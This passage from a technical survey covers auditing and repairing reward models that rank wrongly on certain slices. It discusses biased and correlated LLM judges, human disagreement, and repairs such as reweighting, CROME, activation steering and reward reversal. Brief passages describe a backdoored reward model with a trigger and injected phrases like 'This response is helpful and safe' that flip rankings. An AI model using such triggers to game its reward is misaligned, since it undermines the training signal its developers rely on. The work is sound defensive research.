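Language models can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but they may share the reward model's biases. Let s be the probability that the judge agrees with the reward model when the reward model is right, and c the probability that the judge catches the mistake when it is wrong. Measured accuracy is then

as + (1 − a)(1 − c).

If a reward model is 35% accurate, and the judge checking it accepts 90% of its correct choices (s) but rejects only 40% of its wrong ones (c), its measured accuracy is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 70.5%, so a clear inversion looks like decent performance.

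Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured vague answers much more often than people did, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when used as judges. An auditor who used these judges as the reference could easily miss an inversion on vague answers.

On sycophancy, the judges could have misled the auditor in the other direction, by making the reward models look worse than they were. The judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for the reward models.

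Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. By the same formula as for pairs that share a prompt, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

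Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, because their errors were almost as closely correlated as those of judges from the same company.

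If an auditor knows s and c, the true accuracy follows from the measured one:

a = (measured accuracy + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

The denominator is the judge's Youden's index. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to judges that mark single answers and estimates the judge's error rates from a human-labelled set.

The human labels must come from the suspected slice, because a judge's quality can differ greatly between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large marked Gemma 3's answers, the judge's index was 0.397 in maths but only 0.094 in biology. Dividing by 0.094 turns a 3-percentage-point error in measured accuracy into a 32-point error.

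The index also depended on which model's answers the judge was marking. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Fiedler shows that using one model's calibration for both models in a comparison can make the better one appear clearly worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends a separate calibration for each combination of judge and model, because judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

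Model judges are closer to experts on some tasks and to crowdworkers on others. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), three model judges agreed more with the crowd's majority label than with the experts'. On items where the two majorities differed, one judge matched the crowd 46.3% of the time and the experts 34.0%.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the opposite for three of four qualities of a summary. On the fourth, fluency, both judges and the crowd agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. A judge can therefore be nearly inverted itself on one criterion but useful on the others.

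An auditor can reasonably use a model judge to screen many candidate slices, but should have qualified people label at least enough pairs for a single test before declaring an inversion.

### When people disagree

Some pairs have no agreed answer even among experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts make 1,050 ratings each and found that they sometimes disagreed for good reasons. It therefore compares models with how well the experts agreed with each other, instead of treating their ratings as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that several ratings may be correct, depending on how a rater reads the instructions.

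Combining human ratings into one label hides disagreement between the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that such labels often make model judges appear to match or surpass people, and it reports the agreement between human raters alongside each judge's score.

The auditor can separate the pairs in a suspected slice into those on which people agree and those on which they split, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) does when it examines reward models' margins. Suppose ten people judge each of 100 pairs. On 60 pairs, at least eight people agree, and the reward model matches the majority on 18 of these. On the other 40, the vote is close, and the model matches the majority on 20 of these.

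Over all 100 pairs, accuracy is 38%, with a p-value of about 0.01. On the 60 clear pairs, it is 30%, with a p-value of about 0.001. The auditor could report an inversion for the pairs on which people agree and no finding for the pairs on which they split, provided the cut-off of eight was part of the original plan.

If the close votes come from groups with opposed preferences, the auditor should report accuracy separately for each group, with the number of raters in each.

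## What repairs an inverted area, and at what cost?

Several repairs have raised reward models' accuracy on inverted slices from below 50% to above it. Most also lowered accuracy elsewhere, usually on pairs where the bias that caused the inversion had been helping.

In the two-feature formula, margin = aΔq + bΔℓ, a repair that only reduces b, the weight on length, raises accuracy where the better response is shorter and lowers it where the better response is longer. If b fell to zero, the Easy, Normal and Hard scores on RM-Bench would be about equal. Part of a high Easy score comes from the bias, so losing that part does not mean the model has become worse at judging quality. A repair that raises a, the weight on quality, can improve all three scores, but the model has to learn something new about quality.

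Repairs also differ in what a developer must know before starting:

| Repair | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Reweight the training pairs | A set of test pairs on which the bias shows |
| Add counterfactual pairs | The misleading feature |
| Use a group-robust loss | Which training pairs belong to the slice |
| Train on paraphrases or quality rubrics | Nothing about the slice |
| Collect and curate more data | Nothing about the slice, though it helps |
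| Edit the model's internal state | The misleading feature, with examples |
| Reverse or withhold the reward | Which new inputs belong to the slice |

### Reweighting the training pairs

Patterning, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B, changes how much each training pair counts. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Continue training with added noise to produce many slightly different versions of the model, all close to the original.
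3. For each training pair, measure whether the versions that do well on that pair also do well on the Easy, Normal and Hard test pairs.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Hard pairs.
5. Calculate the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve the target.
6. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Step 3 gives each training pair a "susceptibility" for each test set:

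susceptibility = −Cov(test loss, loss on the pair − average training loss).

The covariance is taken over the versions from step 2. If versions with a low loss on the pair also tend to have a low Hard loss, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. Let sⱼ be the list of three susceptibilities for pair j, t the target and M the sum of sⱼsⱼᵀ over all pairs. The new weight is then

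ρⱼ = 1 + α sⱼᵀM⁻¹t,

where α sets the strength of the change. Wang and colleagues used t = (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, with α = 250. About 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights. For these, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight without its minus sign.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
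| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Hard pairs in chat | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Hard pairs in code | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Hard pairs in maths | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The repair removed the inversion in chat but left the model clearly inverted on Hard pairs in code and maths. Since Easy accuracy fell about as much as Hard accuracy rose, the benefit depends on how common each kind of pair is. If the more elaborate response is better in 60% of the pairs that differ in style, accuracy on those pairs falls by 0.6 × 14.0 − 0.4 × 14.2 = 2.7 points. A developer might still accept that loss, because optimisation can make elaborate wrong answers much more common.

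The gain may be smaller on new pairs, because Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench pairs to set the target and measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength, so it is not a fully independent check.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, which a model should answer. Accuracy there fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal pairs.

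Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to 2,112 training pairs, or 2.8% of the data. In each, the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and had swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting these weights to 1 brought accuracy on the harmless requests back to 83.0% on Easy pairs and 87.7% on Normal pairs, and preserved the overall gain on Hard pairs.

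Setting separate goals for each domain mostly avoided the side effect. Overall Hard accuracy reached 52.6%, but only because safety scores were high. Chat, code and maths were all still below 50%. The drop in the RewardBench 2 score also grew, from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

Cruder reweighting can move the inversion to the opposite slice. Weighting by length alone raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, but it reduced Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. This result comes from one run at a strength matched to patterning, so a milder version might do better.

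Patterning also takes a lot of compute. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, before any retraining. The weights can be reused within a model family, though. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training against a known feature

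If developers know which feature misleads the model, they can add training pairs in which the version of a response with more of that feature is labelled "rejected". Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested. Fine-tuning on these counterfactual pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, while their overall performance on RewardBench stayed roughly the same.

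The average gap between how often models and people preferred a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell much less, so the models came closer to choosing the feature as often as people do, but not always in the same pairs.

Penalising a feature without exception can create a new inversion. People in the same study usually preferred the structured version of an answer, so a model that learned to rank every structured version lower would disagree with them on most of those pairs.

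A group-robust loss requires a slice label for each training pair instead of a named feature. Group-robust training minimises the average loss on whichever slice currently has the highest average loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average over all pairs.

In the earlier example, ordinary training made a scorer that sees only length wrong on the 40% of pairs in which the shorter response won. If those pairs form one slice and the rest form another, the group-robust solution is a margin of 0, with a loss of 0.69 on both slices. Accuracy on the minority slice rises from 0% to 50%, but overall accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. A model that could also judge quality would do better, because using quality lowers the loss on both slices.

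Group-robust training makes the inversion worse if most labels in the slice are wrong. The slice's loss stays high until the model fits those labels, so training pushes the model harder to fit them. Researchers have used group-robust training mainly for classifiers, and its effect on inverted reward models is less certain.

### Training without naming the bias

Paraphrase regularisation assumes only that rewording a response should not change its score. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the responses in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations. They then trained a reward model to minimise the average of

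(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the rating and y′ is the paraphrase of response y. The first term fits the ratings, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone, on the original RewardBench pairs and on the edited pairs in reWordBench.

| Category | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: regularised | Edited pairs: standard | Edited pairs: regularised |
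|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtle conversation pairs, the drop in accuracy caused by the edits shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the model became less accurate on both the original and edited pairs, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

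The method helped with edits not used in training, including the instruction to ignore text placed before the prompt. But the table averages over many kinds of edit, so it does not show whether the method repaired the strongest inversions, such as those caused by misleading code comments.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CROME. A language model lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

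CROME also takes pairs of answers and places them under an unrelated question, where neither answer is any use. It labels these pairs as ties and adds the loss

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where m is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when m = 0. Since the answers are equally useless, any difference in score must come from something other than their quality, and training reduces it. Nobody has to name the misleading feature.

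The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on three base models, with and without these additions, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Base model | Chat Hard | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% → 65.8% | 97.3% → 96.3% | 69.3% → 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.3% → 58.7% | 97.2% → 96.9% | 68.0% → 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.3% → 53.6% | 94.3% → 92.7% | 50.2% → 60.0% |

The clearest repair is on the smallest model, where CROME raised the Chat Hard score from 38.3% to 53.6%. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so the original score is about five standard errors below chance and the repaired score is only 1.5 above it. CROME therefore removed the inversion but may not have left the model with much ability to rank these pairs. On the two larger models, RRM, an earlier method that also adds training comparisons, scored higher than CROME on Chat Hard and lower on safety.

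Large-scale curation has produced the biggest gains. The 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers selected from a pool of 40 million, are about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues reweighted. The comparison that Wang and colleagues reprint includes an older and a newer Skywork model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
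| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

All three scores rose, as we would expect if the model had become better at judging quality instead of merely ignoring style. The two versions may also differ in their training methods, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

Curation did not remove every bias. The newer model is the one that favoured made-up details about invented events, and several curated models overcorrected for length, penalising padded answers.

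### Editing the model's internal state

Other repairs leave the reward model's weights unchanged and alter its internal state while it scores a response. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* to reduce a preference for Markdown formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that were consistently more active with Markdown. SteerRM sets the ten most relevant features to zero and rebuilds the internal state from the rest.

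Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs but fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. Four of the six had started below 50% on Hard pairs. Two of these rose clearly above 50%, to 54.9% and 56.5%, one reached 50.1%, and the Tulu 3 model improved from 33.9% to 44.2%.

The researchers also tried a cruder edit that subtracts the average difference between the internal states for formatted and plain responses. It raised one Skywork model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, but lowered its Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to the average difference mixing formatting with quality. That would account for the fall in Normal accuracy to 54.0%, close to chance. But an Easy accuracy of 20.8% means the edit also reversed the bias, making the model favour plain text.

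Fein and colleagues remove a single direction from the state h that the output layer turns into a score. To find the direction for length, they average the states for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and w is the output layer, removing p changes the score from r to

r − (p · h)(w · p).

The correction is large when the feature is strong in the response (p · h) and the output layer rewards it (w · p). In the older DeBERTa model, the correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the preference for certain list positions in three.

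For one Skywork model, half-strength removal of the directions linked to stated confidence left the correlation between stated confidence and correctness at 0.35, but full-strength removal lowered it to 0.13.

Linear repair did not work for two of the biases, sycophancy and the tendency to favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. The inversion on wrong suggestions from users therefore still has no linear repair.

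A repair can also target a known trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested this on pairs that a model ranked correctly until an edit to the pair reversed the ranking, so accuracy on the edited pairs started at 0%. In a backdoored model, suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the edited harmlessness pairs and kept 95.6% of the unedited pairs correct.

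For a Skywork model misled by phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe", a small learned correction restored 81.3% of rankings but broke 3.9% of the unedited ones. At those rates, the correction improves accuracy only if more than about 4.6% of pairs contain such phrases. This estimate overstates the harm somewhat, because the test left out unedited pairs that the model had ranked wrongly and that the correction might have fixed. The same kind of correction restored only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs.

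### Reversing or withholding the reward

A developer who can recognise the inverted slice can reverse the reward there, but a detector will also flag some inputs by mistake. Let p now be the detector's precision, the share of flagged pairs that really belong to the slice. If the reward model's accuracy is a_in on those pairs and a_out on the pairs flagged by mistake, its accuracy on all flagged pairs is

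A = p × a_in + (1 − p) × a_out.

Reversing every verdict changes this to 1 − A, which is an improvement only if A is below one half. Solving for p gives

p > (a_out − 0.5) / (a_out − a_in).

With a_in = 0.3 and a_out = 0.9, p must exceed 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Giving every response to a flagged prompt the same score withholds the reward and amounts to 50% accuracy on those prompts if ties count as half correct.

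| Precision | Keep the reward | Withhold it | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Withholding is useful when the precision or either accuracy is uncertain, but it is never the best choice when all three are known exactly. If a developer believes the precision is 80% but it is really 50%, reversing gives 40% accuracy, while withholding still gives 50%. Under GRPO, equal rewards produce no update, so the policy changes on those prompts only through what it learns from other prompts.

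High precision is hard to achieve for a rare slice. If the slice makes up 5% of prompts and the detector finds 90% of them, it can wrongly flag at most about 2.4% of other prompts and still reach a precision of two thirds. For a slice of 1%, the limit is about 0.45%. The detector of reversed pairs described earlier, with a precision of about 15% at that frequency, would be far too imprecise.

Reversing a reward model by multiplying its scores by −1 is riskier in best-of-n sampling than pairwise accuracy suggests, because the system then keeps the response that the model scored lowest. The model may rank typical bad answers above good ones and still give its lowest scores to broken text. With 64 draws, the reversed reward could then select a cut-off or incoherent answer. Developers should therefore test the reversed reward at the number of draws they intend to use.

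The condition also assumes a rule that can be applied without knowing which response is better, which excludes slices such as RM-Bench's Hard pairs. For these, developers have to deal with the misleading feature itself.

### Do ensembles help?

Combining several reward models does not repair an inversion that they share. If five models each have 30% accuracy on a slice and make independent errors, a majority vote is right on only 16% of pairs. If their errors are identical, the vote stays at 30%. Outside the slice, a vote of five models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would be right on 99% of pairs, so the ensemble would look better overall while doing worse on the slice.

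An ensemble can help if most of its members are accurate in the inverted subdomain. If three models are each right 80% of the time, two are each right 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 72% of the time.

Models trained on the same data are unlikely to provide that variety. The five baseline models that Wang and colleagues trained shared the same inversions on Hard pairs, so disagreement between them would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Reward models from different developers may work better for some failures. In the jailbreak test by Wu and colleagues, half of the models remained accurate.

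### Tests on policies

Wu and colleagues tested their repair by drawing 64 responses to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. They tested this best-of-64 sampling on its own and also fine-tuned a language model to imitate the kept responses. Outputs produced using the regularised reward model beat those produced using the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases for training, so its preferences may have favoured the repaired model. Imitating selected responses is also a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning with GRPO.

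Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME with best-of-n sampling, using GPT-4 as the judge. With four draws, CROME's selection won 28.1% of comparisons and the standard reward model's won 13.9%, with ties in the rest. With 32 draws, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The gap widened because there were fewer ties, while CROME's share of the decided comparisons stayed at about 67% under the stronger selection.

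The linear correction for length had a smaller effect. In best-of-64 sampling on school maths questions, it raised average accuracy over five reward models from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended prompts, four of the five models selected better responses after the correction, according to a measure that adjusts for length.

The main results for patterning and SteerRM are accuracies on preference pairs, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves policy training to future work. The policy tests of the other repairs average over whole sets of prompts, so they do not show whether responses improved on the prompts where the original reward model was inverted.
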